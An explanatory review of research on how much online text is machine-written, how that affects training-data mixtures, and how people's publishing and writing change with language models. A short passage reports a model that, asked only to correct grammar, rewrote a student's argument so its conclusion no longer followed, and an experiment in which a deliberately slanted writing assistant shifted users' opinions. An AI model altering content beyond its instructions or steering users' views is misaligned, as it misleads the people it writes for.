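If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the overall share lies in a narrow range, between 22.9% and 24.4% (the 95% credible interval). The most important assumption is about the detectors' errors after 2022, because a rise in flagged pages can come from more machine text or more false positives. The main model allows the error rates to shift once, after the last of the old snapshots, and then holds them constant. Fifteen versions of the model with this single shift and a trend over time gave shares between 22.3% and 24.2%.

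In a trial on a small subsample, Visokay and colleagues let the false-positive rate change from snapshot to snapshot instead of assuming a single shift. The data could not distinguish the two versions, but with the changing rate, the late acceleration became a decline and the final share was between 9% and 22%. Hardt's calculation of feedback strength has the same difficulty. The growth since 2022 is too large for detector error to explain easily, but the acceleration since 2025 depends on assuming a single shift.

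The false-positive rates were measured on human writing from 2021 and earlier. If people have since picked up phrases from models, detectors may now mistake more human writing for model output.

### Why Pew found one page in ten

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. Open Pangram flagged 10% of the pages in the last snapshot. The two studies used the same archive and detector, a month apart, but this one found 10% and the other 24%.

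Comparing only English pages widens the gap, because Visokay and colleagues' figure for those pages is 32.8%. If the Pew sample included pages that combine English with another language, the comparable figure would be about 28%, still almost three times as high as Pew's.

The correction for detector errors explains little of the gap between Pew Research Center's 10% and the 32.8% estimate. Pew reported the flagged share uncorrected, and says that Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 73%, correction raises Pew's 10% to about 13%. To reach 32.8%, the detector would have to have caught only 28% of the machine text on English pages, far less than on any English benchmark.

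Much of the gap comes from which pages each study counted. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text of each page, without menus and footers, and dropped pages where this text was shorter than 500 characters. They kept 58% of the pages that Common Crawl captured. The Pew researchers gave the detector all the body text of every English page in their sample, including pages that consist mostly of navigation or product listings. If 32.8% of the pages that Visokay and colleagues kept contain machine text and the pages they dropped contain none, the share of all pages is about 19%. When they recalculated their results for all English pages, without extracting the main text, they estimated that the detector would flag roughly 13–19%. Pew's 10% lies below this range, although Visokay and colleagues describe the range as bracketing it.

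The remaining difference may come from the studies' cut-off scores for flagging a page. The Pew researchers used a cut-off of 0.2, which they chose to match the results of a commercial version of Pangram. Their set-up flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, whereas Visokay and colleagues' set-up flagged 4.5% of old English-language pages and so seems to flag pages more readily. Differences in text extraction could have the same effect, and neither study separates the two. The higher estimate has the more relevant denominator for training data, because a page with hardly any prose contributes little to a corpus.

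The two studies found machine text to be common in the same places. In the first half of 2026, Bestvater and colleagues found it on 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages, and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

They also counted words and punctuation that models often use, which requires no detector. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026. The rate for a list of typical words, including "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 11.9 to 26.0 over the same period. This was slightly down from 28.2 in late 2025, although the share of flagged pages was still growing. Newer models may overuse different words, so such counts are a poor measure of how much text models write. The counts also include em dashes from people who have started to use more of them.

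### A third to a half of new pages

Studies of the flow of new text report much higher shares. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, drew 33 monthly samples from the Wayback Machine, covering August 2022 to May 2025. For each address, they retrieved the oldest archived version, took the longest paragraph and discarded it if it had fewer than 100 words or was not in English. They chose a commercial version of Pangram as their detector after comparing it with three others on texts of different lengths, formats and languages. By mid-2025, Pangram classified about 35% of new websites as written by a model or with a model's help, up from almost none before ChatGPT. They did not correct this figure for detector errors. An address can exist for years before the Wayback Machine first captures it, so the sample probably includes some older pages,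 which would lower the share.

The Pew study also found 35% for newer pages, but this agreement is partly a coincidence. Its figure covers pages in the July 2026 snapshot with a publication date after November 2022, so it averages over more than three and a half years, including early months when models wrote very little of the web. Pew notes that only 10–15% of pages contain a publication date and that these are not a random subset. If undated newer pages were similar to dated ones, newer pages could make up only about a quarter of the snapshot, given an overall machine-text share of 10%. If they make up more than that, undated newer pages must contain less machine text than dated ones.

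The highest figure comes from Graphite, a digital marketing agency. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, Graphite took 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl, published from January 2020 to March 2026, and ran them through three commercial detectors. It classed an article as primarily AI-generated if the detectors attributed most of its text to a model or to a person with a model's help. Such articles made up 35.9% of new ones within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years. Since early 2025, their share has stayed around half. Visokay and colleagues point out that Graphite corrects for false positives but not for machine text that the detectors miss, and that it reports no margin of error.

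| Study | What it counted | Latest data | Correction | Machine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Stock: pages in all languages with at least 500 characters of main text | August 2026 | False positives and missed text | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Stock: English pages | July 2026 | None | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | None | 35% |
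| Dolezal and colleagues | Flow: English websites at first capture | May 2025 | None | 35% |
| Graphite | Flow: dated English articles and listicles | March 2026 | False positives only | About 50% |

### A level flow and a rising stock

The machine-written share of all web pages can keep rising after the share of new pages levels off, because new pages keep replacing old ones and adding to the total. This may explain why Graphite reports a plateau while Visokay and colleagues report acceleration. Suppose models write half of all new pages, new pages make up a fifth of all pages each year, and the machine-written share of all pages starts at 10%. That share then rises to 18%, 24% and 30% over the next three years.

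However, the yearly gains in this example shrink from 8 points to 6.4 and then 5.1 as the machine share of the stock approaches that of new pages. A constant share among new pages can therefore explain why the share of the stock is still rising, but not why it is rising faster. The discrepancy is large in the study by Visokay and colleagues, where the machine share of English pages rose by 10.8 points a year after January 2025, from about 16% to 33%. If models wrote half of all new pages throughout that period, new pages would have had to make up about 40% of the stock every year to produce this rise.

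One likely explanation is that the two studies cover different kinds of pages. Graphite looked only at dated articles, and by 2025 models were writing half of the new ones. Other pages, such as small businesses' descriptions of their services, could have followed later, which would fit with recent growth being concentrated on sites that few others link to. Growth also spread to other languages. On pages that mix English with another language, it rose from 2.7 points per year before January 2025 to 9.2 points per year afterwards.

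Measurement error could also produce either pattern. If the detectors miss more text from newer models, the flow may have kept rising after 2025 without Graphite detecting it. If Open Pangram's false-positive rate has increased, the stock may have grown more steadily than it appears. The Pew data also show faster growth, with the flagged share of .com pages rising by 1.7 points between early 2024 and early 2025 and by 3.9 points over the following year, but they come from the same detector and so can't rule out this error. The evidence that the machine-written share of the stock is rising is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the rise is accelerating.

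### How machine text differs from human text online

In the mixture equation, machine text changes the corpus only if models write differently from people. Dolezal and colleagues tested for several such differences in their monthly samples. For each, they checked whether a property of the text rose or fell with that month's share of machine text.

The study measured the diversity of content by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating how similar the texts were. Similarity was higher in months with more machine text (correlation 0.47, p = 0.004). Machine-written and assisted sites were also 33% more similar to each other than human-written sites were, though both averages were low, at 0.070 and 0.053. The tone of the web also became more positive (correlation 0.56, p = 0.0003), and the average positivity score of machine-written and assisted sites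 was about twice that of human-written sites.

To test accuracy, the researchers had a language model extract up to five factual claims from each site, and 50 people checked them against published sources. The rate of false claims did not rise with the machine share (correlation −0.19, p = 0.27). The researchers also found no clear evidence that writing styles were becoming more alike, measured by how many three-character sequences texts had in common (correlation 0.24, p = 0.17). In their surveys of American adults, 75% believed that false information was increasing with machine text, and 83% believed that individual styles were disappearing.

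With 33 months of data, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to reach the usual standard of significance, so these tests could easily miss a moderate effect on style. Three-character sequences are also a crude measure of style. The positive results could be spurious, because the machine share rose almost throughout the period and would correlate with anything else that rose over the same years. The direct comparisons between machine and human sites avoid this problem, but the two groups may cover different topics, and a site that sells mattresses will be more cheerful than a news site whoever writes it.

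### From web pages to λ

None of these shares is λ itself, because developers do not train on a random sample of the web. Let m be the machine share of the text that a developer collects. Let q be the chance that the developer keeps a piece of machine text, divided by the chance of keeping a piece of human text. Then

λ = qm / (qm + 1 − m).

With m = 0.24, λ is 24% if the developer's filters are equally likely to keep machine and human text. It falls to 14% if they are half as likely to keep machine text as human text (q = 0.5) and rises to 39% if they are twice as likely (q = 2). None of these studies measured q, which could be above or below one. Favoring well-linked sites would lower λ, since these contain less machine text. Favoring long documents might raise it, because Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30% of pages with at least 300 words contain machine text, against 15% of the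 shortest pages. But that comparison assumes the detectors are equally sensitive at every length.

To find websites on which models wrote most of the prose, He and Govindan first passed every page through an ordinary quality filter, the one used for Dolma, an open training corpus. The filter removes text with faults such as heavy repetition, too few common English words or too many bullet points. These criteria have nothing to do with authorship, and fluent machine text can easily meet them. The filter kept about 85% of the pages that had enough English text.

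They then ran Binoculars on 15 of the remaining pages from each site and classified the site by the spread of its scores. On test sites, this method missed 1.5% of machine-written sites, compared with 15% when it used a single page, and wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites. It almost never flagged sites where a model had polished text written by people. By this measure, models wrote most of the text on 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026, up from 2.0% in late 2022. The true share is probably higher, because open detectors such as Binoculars often miss text from the newest models. A filter of this kind therefore leaves much machine text in place. Filters designed to find machine text could remove more, but they would make the same kinds of errors as the detectors.

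The share of model-written text, m, also depends on the age of the text. A developer who adds only pages published since the previous round would start with an m between a third and a half for English. One who combines snapshots going back to 2008, when Common Crawl's archive begins, would start with a much lower share. Developers also use text from outside the web. Dolezal and colleagues expect little effect on the training stages after pretraining, because these mostly use newly generated data or data from interactive environments.

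The share of words written by models may also differ from the share of pages flagged. It may be lower because most of these studies count a page in full even if a model only edited part of it, or higher if flagged pages are longer than average. The mixture equation has a single model Pₜ, but the machine text on the web comes from several years of models by different companies.

Finally, λ can rise without any new machine text. Common Crawl does not reach pages behind logins or on sites that block its crawler, so these pages are missing from both the samples and any corpus built on its snapshots. If 24 of every 100 crawlable pages contain machine text, and the operators of 20 human-written pages then block crawlers, the machine share of the remaining 80 is 30%.

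## What people no longer publish in the open

The machine share can also rise because people publish less. Suppose a developer's new text consists of 80 units from people and 20 from models, so λ is 20%. If human output falls to 60 units while machine output stays at 20, λ rises to 20/80, or 25%. If human output had stayed at 80, models would have had to produce a third more text to reach the same share.

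The best evidence on whether people are publishing less in the open comes from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, and Wikipedia. Both keep dated records of contributions, and model developers have long used both as training data.

### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared weekly posts (questions and answers) on Stack Overflow with those on four similar sites where they expected ChatGPT to matter less. Two were about mathematics, which ChatGPT was then poor at. The others were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, chosen because OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the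 change on the comparison sites from the change on Stack Overflow, so that events affecting all five sites equally cancel out.

By this measure, posting on Stack Overflow was 15% lower on average over the six months after ChatGPT's release, and about 25% lower by the end of April 2023. Questions alone fell by 10% on average, though this estimate is less certain. The researchers regard 25% as a lower bound because some people on the comparison sites also used ChatGPT.

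In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) predicted visits to Stack Overflow from a weighted combination of other popular websites whose traffic had tracked its own before ChatGPT's release. About a million fewer people a day visited than predicted, a shortfall equal to 12% of earlier traffic. They also compared the number of questions on the site's 50 most popular topics with the number asked in the same months a year earlier and found a marked fall, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put at roughly 20% within 15 weeks. Burtch and colleagues found no fall on Reddit forums about the same topics. They suggest that people go to Reddit partly for company, which a chatbot replaces less easily than information.

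New questions on Stack Overflow have since almost stopped. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports 3,862 in December 2025, 78% fewer than a year earlier, compared with more than 200,000 a month in early 2014. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* extends the count to July 2026. It also describes a thirtyfold fall in seven months, but if Techzine's December figure is right, the fall was less than threefold.

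### How much of the fall is due to language models

Stack Overflow was shrinking long before ChatGPT. Weekly posts fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of a faster decline in questions to June 2020. By then programmers had alternatives. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* mentions video tutorials and groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram, where asking a question was less intimidating than under Stack Overflow's strict moderators. Moderation and ChatGPT are partly connected as causes of the decline, since people who disliked the moderators had more reason to leave once a chatbot would answer their questions politely.

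The old trend can't explain the break at the end of 2022. Weekly posts had been falling by an average of about 7,000 a year, which would have meant a drop of about 3,500 in six months, but they fell by 20,000. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found larger falls for programming languages with more public code on GitHub, where programmers share their projects (correlation −0.45). ChatGPT had more material to learn from in those languages, so it probably answered questions about them better. A general loss of interest in the site would not obviously produce this pattern.

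Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*. They compared 26 Reddit forums for practical advice on topics such as law and personal finance with 90 hobby forums over the same months. Relative to the hobby forums, posting in the advice forums rose by 5.1% in the first six months after ChatGPT's release, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. They then repeated the analysis for 66 earlier dates, treating each as the release date. Some of these dates showed apparent effects as large as the published ones, because posting trends already differed between kinds of forum. For example, forums for idle curiosity lost 18% of their posts relative to the hobby forums after the release, but they had been shrinking at about that rate beforehand.

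Ibrahim and Zaki estimate that the share of machine-written posts rose by 2–3 percentage points more in advice forums than in hobby forums. That is too little to hide a loss of human posts as large as the smallest decline that earlier studies had reported for Reddit, which would have required 5.1 points.

This is good evidence that people did not abandon public advice forums in early 2023. It weakens the Stack Overflow estimate less, because the drift Ibrahim and Zaki measured was between groups of Reddit forums, and Stack Overflow's decline steepened abruptly after ChatGPT appeared. But they are right that comparing one site with others can't exclude a cause specific to that site.

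The causal estimates also stop in May 2023. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not extend their analysis because better models were by then becoming available to people on the comparison sites as well. The much larger losses since then have no comparable estimate. Earlier losses may have caused some of the later ones, because experts have less reason to answer on a site with fewer readers, and people have less reason to ask when answers are slow. On a sister site for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain, *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) found that questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, while the median wait for a first answer rose from 3.4 to 12.8 hours. But a slump in cryptocurrency coincided with the arrival of chatbots, and an earlier slump had cut questions by 64%.

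### Which questions disappeared

If people withdrew a random selection of their posts, λ would rise but the remaining human text would have the same frequencies as before. Let u(x) be the chance that someone who would have posted a text x no longer does. The human text that still appears is then proportional to

H(x) × (1 − u(x)).

When u is the same for every text, the only effect is to reduce the amount of H. When people are more likely to take routine questions than hard ones to a model, routine questions make up a smaller share of the human part of the corpus. Suppose that programmers would post 80 routine and 20 hard questions a week, but now take 90% of the routine ones and half of the hard ones to a chatbot. They then post 8 routine and 10 hard questions, so the routine share falls from 80% to about 44%.

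| | Without a chatbot | Taken to the chatbot | Still posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Hard questions | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Hard questions as a share of the total | 20% | 12% | 56% |

The share of hard questions almost triples although their number has halved. Nobody in this example has changed how they write.

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar change on Stack Overflow. They had a language model grade 54,600 questions, mostly about Python, from basic to advanced. The questions dated from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after it. Basic questions fell from an average of 33.5% of the total before the release to about 6.7% at the end of the period, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. The code in the questions also became more complex. Topics with the most questions before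 ChatGPT lost share to rarer ones, a shift that did not appear in a check of the years 2019–2022.

These figures are shares, however, and Han and colleagues go too far when they suggest that complex knowledge "persists". Even if the share of advanced questions rises from 15% to 53.8%, their number falls if the total number of questions drops by more than 72%. Questions on the whole site fell by 78% in 2025 alone. Unless Python was an exception, people now post far fewer advanced questions too.

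Earlier evidence on quality is consistent with this. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no clear change in the votes that readers gave to posts, so ChatGPT was not simply replacing bad ones. Their findings differ from those of Burtch and colleagues on who left. In the first study, posts by first-time posters fell by only 8% relative to the comparison sites, compared with about 22% for people with 1–100 earlier posts and 15% for those with more. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of the accounts asking questions rose, which suggests that newer members left first. The studies use different measures, and someone with ten posts may have joined last month, but that does not fully explain the result for first-time posters. Experts mainly withdrew answers, which contain most of the explanation that a model could learn from.

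The chance u(x) depends on how well the deployed model answers, so this kind of withdrawal is performative. The Ethereum study describes the archive after 2022 as a filtered sample of questions that an assistant did not resolve. A developer who trains on it gets unusually many cases where earlier models failed, which may be useful, but also gets a distorted picture of what people ask. The old archive still contains millions of routine exchanges, but none about software released after people stopped posting them.

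### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia's readership and its editing need separate evidence, because fewer visits do not by themselves remove any text. Readership has clearly fallen. According to Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. Human visitors are difficult to count because some bots are built to evade detection. According to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*, the Foundation investigated a surge of apparently human visitors, found that they were such bots, and reclassified its traffic from March to August.

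The Foundation attributes the fall to AI answers and to people looking for information on social media. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, isolate the effect of AI Overviews, the summaries Google displays above its search results. Google made them standard in the United States in May 2024 but in the European Union only in 2025, so the researchers compared search visits to about half a million English articles with visits to the German versions, and did the same with French. English visits fell by 5.5% relative to German and 4.8% relative to French, or roughly 100 million visits a month. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and the summaries appear for only some searches, so the effect on searches that showed a summary was probably larger.

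The evidence for a fall in editing is much weaker. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 write its own version of 2,206 popular, recently created articles. They then compared the articles that closely resembled the model's version with those that did not. Once ChatGPT was available, the similar articles lost about 29,000 monthly views relative to the others in their first six months. They also lost about seven monthly edits relative to the others, but this difference was not significant at the 5% level and was close to zero for older articles.

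Even the result for views needs careful interpretation, because activity on the similar articles hardly changed and the gap came from growth in the dissimilar ones. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so the dissimilar group may include many articles about later events, which could have attracted readers for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

Broader studies find little change among editors. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) found a significant difference in editor numbers in only five language editions, and ChatGPT was not available for three of those languages. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, examined almost 25 years of English Wikipedia and found short-term changes after ChatGPT but little evidence of a break in the long-run trends. One such trend is that a shrinking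 core of editors does a growing share of the work of running the site.

The number of new Wikipedia editors has been falling since before chatbots existed. An essay in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reports that new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while the volume of edits rose by 37%. The essay argues that AI sped up the decline but did not start it, and blames a generation that scrolls instead of searching. The edit count is also a poor measure of how much prose people write, because it can include bots' corrections and text that editors produced with a model.

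So far, Wikipedia has lost readers without a comparable loss of edits. Editing may still fall, because most editors start as readers. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes the Foundation's warning that with fewer visits, "fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content".

### Text that people write but crawlers do not collect

A programmer who asks a chatbot instead of Stack Overflow still writes out the question, often at length, but the text goes to the company that runs the chatbot. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that this company may be able to learn from it while competitors and the public cannot. *Coding Alone?* finds a related change on GitHub, where individual programmers' output has become less closely linked to their participation in public reviews and discussions. Some of that exchange may have moved to other channels.

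Site owners can also restrict training on their public text, usually with a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers that may not collect their pages, or with a ban in their terms of use. The file is only a request, and crawlers can ignore it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), the first audit of these restrictions, describes a rapid decline of the "AI data commons", the shared pool of web text that developers train on.

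The number of sites with restrictions is a poor measure of the text lost, because one newspaper's archive can hold more prose than thousands of small business sites. Restrictions mainly affect new text, since developers already have copies of older pages. The restrictions therefore matter most to a developer who wants new human text to offset the growth in machine text.

Restrictions don't affect every developer equally. OpenAI has agreements with Stack Overflow and Reddit, and Google licensed Reddit's content in February 2024. Developers without such a licence who respect the restrictions collect less human text from the same web, so their λ is higher.

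## How writing with a model's help changes the text

Much of the text that people still publish openly now contains some of a model's wording. This text appears under a human name, so it looks like human writing in a corpus. Researchers know most about its extent in science, because databases hold millions of dated abstracts from before and after ChatGPT's release.

### Excess words in scientific papers

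Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, studied word use in 15.1 million English abstracts of biomedical papers. For each word, they used the trend of 2021 and 2022 to project the share of abstracts that would contain it in 2024, then compared that projection with the actual share. Epidemiologists estimate the death toll of a pandemic in the same way, by comparing the deaths in a year with the number expected from earlier years.

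In 2024, the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. Almost all the words that were more common than expected that year were style words that fit a paper on any subject, and two-thirds of these were verbs. When a new disease changes the vocabulary, the words that become more common are mostly nouns such as "coronavirus".

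If human writers' use of "potential" had followed its earlier trend, at least 5.2% of abstracts must have gone through a model to produce the extra uses. Combining words raises this minimum. The share of abstracts with at least one of 291 rarer style words was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected, and the share with at least one of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", was 13.4 points higher. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two figures and concluded that authors had used a model on at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024.

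The true share could be much higher, because this calculation misses assisted abstracts that contain none of the words and those that would have contained one anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, use the same formula that corrects a detector's flagged share for errors, with the presence of a word in place of a flag:

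assisted share = (observed frequency − human frequency) / (frequency in assisted text − human frequency).

Here the frequency is the share of texts that contain a given word, or at least one word from a given set. The frequency in assisted text is unknown but cannot exceed one, and setting it to one gives the smallest assisted share that fits the data. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. The simple gap is 17 points, but dividing it by the 67% of abstracts expected not to contain the word raises the minimum assisted share to 25%. Holzwarth and colleagues then chose sets of words so large that nearly every assisted text should contain at least one, which brings the minimum close to the true value. In simulations where they knew the assisted share, the method was off by less than two percentage points.

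Among 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers, the estimated share of abstracts written with a model's help rose from 31% in 2024 to 68% in December 2025. The estimate for full papers that month was 89%. A paper counts as assisted if a model changed any part of it, so longer texts are more likely to count. In random 255-word passages, the December share was 40% overall, ranging from 32% in methods sections to 68% in discussions.

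These higher estimates depend heavily on what unaided authors would have written. In a version of the analysis with 251 marker words, 17% of papers contained none of them in 2022, and only 5% in 2025. The earlier trend implies that about 16% of unaided papers would have contained none in 2025. Unaided papers can then make up at most 5/16 of the total, or about a third, so the estimate for that year is 68% assisted. But if unaided authors had picked up enough of these words to lower the 16% to 10%, the same data would imply that only 50% of papers were assisted.

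Both teams acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of using models from the effect of people adopting the models' words, but they expect adoption to be the smaller and slower effect. A high figure is plausible because more than 70% of respondents to a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley said they used models to help with writing.

### Press releases, complaints and peer reviews

Researchers can also estimate the share of model text by having a model produce examples. For *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) had a language model review scientific papers using the instructions that human reviewers receive. They recorded how often each adjective appeared in sentences from these reviews and from older human ones. If "commendable" appeared in 1% of human sentences, 11% of model sentences and 2% of sentences in new reviews, a mixture with 10%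 model sentences would produce that result. The full method uses all the adjectives together to find the share of model sentences that makes the new reviews most probable.

By this estimate, models had written or substantially modified 10.6% of sentences in reviews for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference. The figure was 16.9% for EMNLP 2023, a conference on language technology, while reviews for the Nature journals showed no significant sign of model use. The share was higher among reviews submitted in the last three days before a deadline.

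The result can depend strongly on which model the researchers use and how they prompt it. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 produced estimates of 35% and 18%.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach outside science. The method wrongly attributed to models about 1–3% of text written before ChatGPT's release.

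| Type of text | Share in late 2023 | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the US consumer finance regulator | 15.3% (August) | 17.7% (August 2024) |
| Company press releases on Newswire | 24.3% (December) | 23.8% (September 2024) |
| Company press releases on PRNewswire | 16.4% (December) | About the same (September 2024) |
| United Nations press releases | 10.1% (third quarter) | 13.7% (third quarter of 2024) |

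Model text made up roughly 5–10% of small firms' job postings on LinkedIn in October 2023, and up to 15% for young small firms. Complaints from areas with fewer university graduates contained slightly more model text than those from other areas (19.9% against 17.4%), which is unusual for a new technology.

Growth slowed everywhere in the table after 2023. Either use levelled off, or newer models came to write less like the examples used to make the estimates. The biomedical figures suggest that use had not reached its limit everywhere in 2024, since the assisted share of abstracts more than doubled by the end of 2025.

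### What a model changes when it edits

Measuring how a model's help changes a text requires knowing what the author would have written without it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) approximates this well with 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021. An expert commented on each first draft, and the students then revised their own work. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with five instructions that ranged from correcting grammar to expanding the essay.

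The models replaced far more words than the students did. Most of the students' revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3 on a measure that is zero when two texts use the same words equally often. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.48, and GPT-5 mini's changes were nearly three times as large as the students'. Even when the researchers asked only for necessary corrections, the models removed 31–56% of pronouns and increased the number of adjectives by 40–87%. The students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

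Some edits also changed the argument. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, which no longer followed. It also dropped the "perhaps".

Abdulhai and colleagues also converted each essay into an embedding, a numerical representation of its meaning. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved them much further and in a common direction, into a region where none of the students' essays lay. This happened with all three models and, to a lesser degree, with the grammar instruction.

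An embedding also reflects wording, so some of this movement may come from the missing pronouns. The examples show that a grammar edit can reverse a claim, but not how often this happens. The experts' comments also covered content, which could have conflicted with the instruction to correct only grammar. This conflict is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the models changed emotional language even more when they received no comments. A fairer comparison would include a human copy editor, who might also change more than authors do in their own drafts.

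### Opinions and judgements

In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 people to a group that could use GPT-4o mini and 45 to a group without a model. Of those with access, 28 had the model write little or none of their text and the other 27 relied on it heavily. The proportion of essays that took no side was 69% higher among heavy users than in the group without a model, a relative increase equivalent to a rise from 30% to 51%.

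Participants were randomly assigned access to the model, but they chose whether to use it heavily. People with no strong view on money may have been more willing to let a model write for them. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not would avoid this problem. If light users wrote neutral essays as often as the group without a model, that comparison would show an increase in neutral essays of about 34%, which is hard to establish with 100 people. The study also used another language model, GPT-4o, to classify which essays were neutral.

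An experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) provides more direct evidence that a model can influence opinions. According to *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026), participants wrote with a model configured to favour one side of a debate, and this shifted both the arguments they wrote and the attitudes they reported afterwards. Because the slant was deliberate, the experiment shows that such influence is possible but gives little evidence of how strongly an ordinary assistant exerts it.

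Using a model may also change the conclusions that professional writers reach. Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 that each had one review that the Pangram detector classed as human and one that it classed as machine-written. (Pangram classed 21% of all the conference's reviews as machine-written, but this is a share of whole reviews and is not directly comparable with the 10.6% of sentences in 2024.) The machine-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. Their abstract describes this difference as a full point, but it is 0.3.

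The reasons for the scores differed more. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to list a lack of clarity as a weakness, while machine-written reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility. Both kinds of review covered the same papers, so differences between papers cannot explain this, but differences between reviewers might. Liang and colleagues had found more model text in late reviews and in reviews by people who reported low confidence, and a hurried or unsure reviewer may judge a paper differently even without a model.

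### Editing a draft back into one's own style

Editing a model's draft should restore some of the writer's own style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues tested this with 81 people, using texts for which personal style matters, such as wedding vows and apologies. Each participant wrote two texts alone. For each of four more texts, they listed the details to include, received a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini and edited it for at least two minutes.

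The researchers measured style with a program that recognises authors by their writing habits. They report differences between averages in units of standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the writer's unaided style, after editing against before | 0.55 higher |
| Similarity to model text, after editing against before | 0.41 lower |
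| Edited text's similarity to the writer's unaided style, against its similarity to model text | 1.43 lower |
| Similarity between different people's texts, edited against unaided | 1.42 higher |
| Similarity between different people's texts, edited against unedited drafts | 0.69 lower |

Editing brought the drafts closer to each writer's style, but they remained much closer to the model's. Participants did not seem to notice this, and rated their edited texts just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations). The program's measurements correlated only weakly with these ratings (0.24).

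The program may respond to features that people do not consider part of their style. It also compared the edited texts with only two unaided texts per person, written for different tasks, so it may have missed some of what participants restored. The details in the texts were invented, and people might edit real wedding vows more carefully.

The edits suggest why traces of the model remain. Some participants removed em dashes and words such as "dive", which many readers associate with models. Others changed "assistance" to "help", or added typing errors that made the text more recognisably theirs. People can only remove the features they notice, and few know all the ones that distinguish a model's prose from their own.

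Heavy users of the model in Abdulhai and colleagues' study did notice a difference. They rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without a model rated theirs, yet they were equally satisfied with them. In both studies, people accepted text that differed from what they would have written alone, whether or not they recognised the difference.

### Better texts that resemble each other

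Individual writers may have good reason to accept a model's help. In Baumler and colleagues' study, participants found editing a draft somewhat less demanding than writing alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way on similar texts. Researchers who publish in a second language can use a model to write more fluent English.

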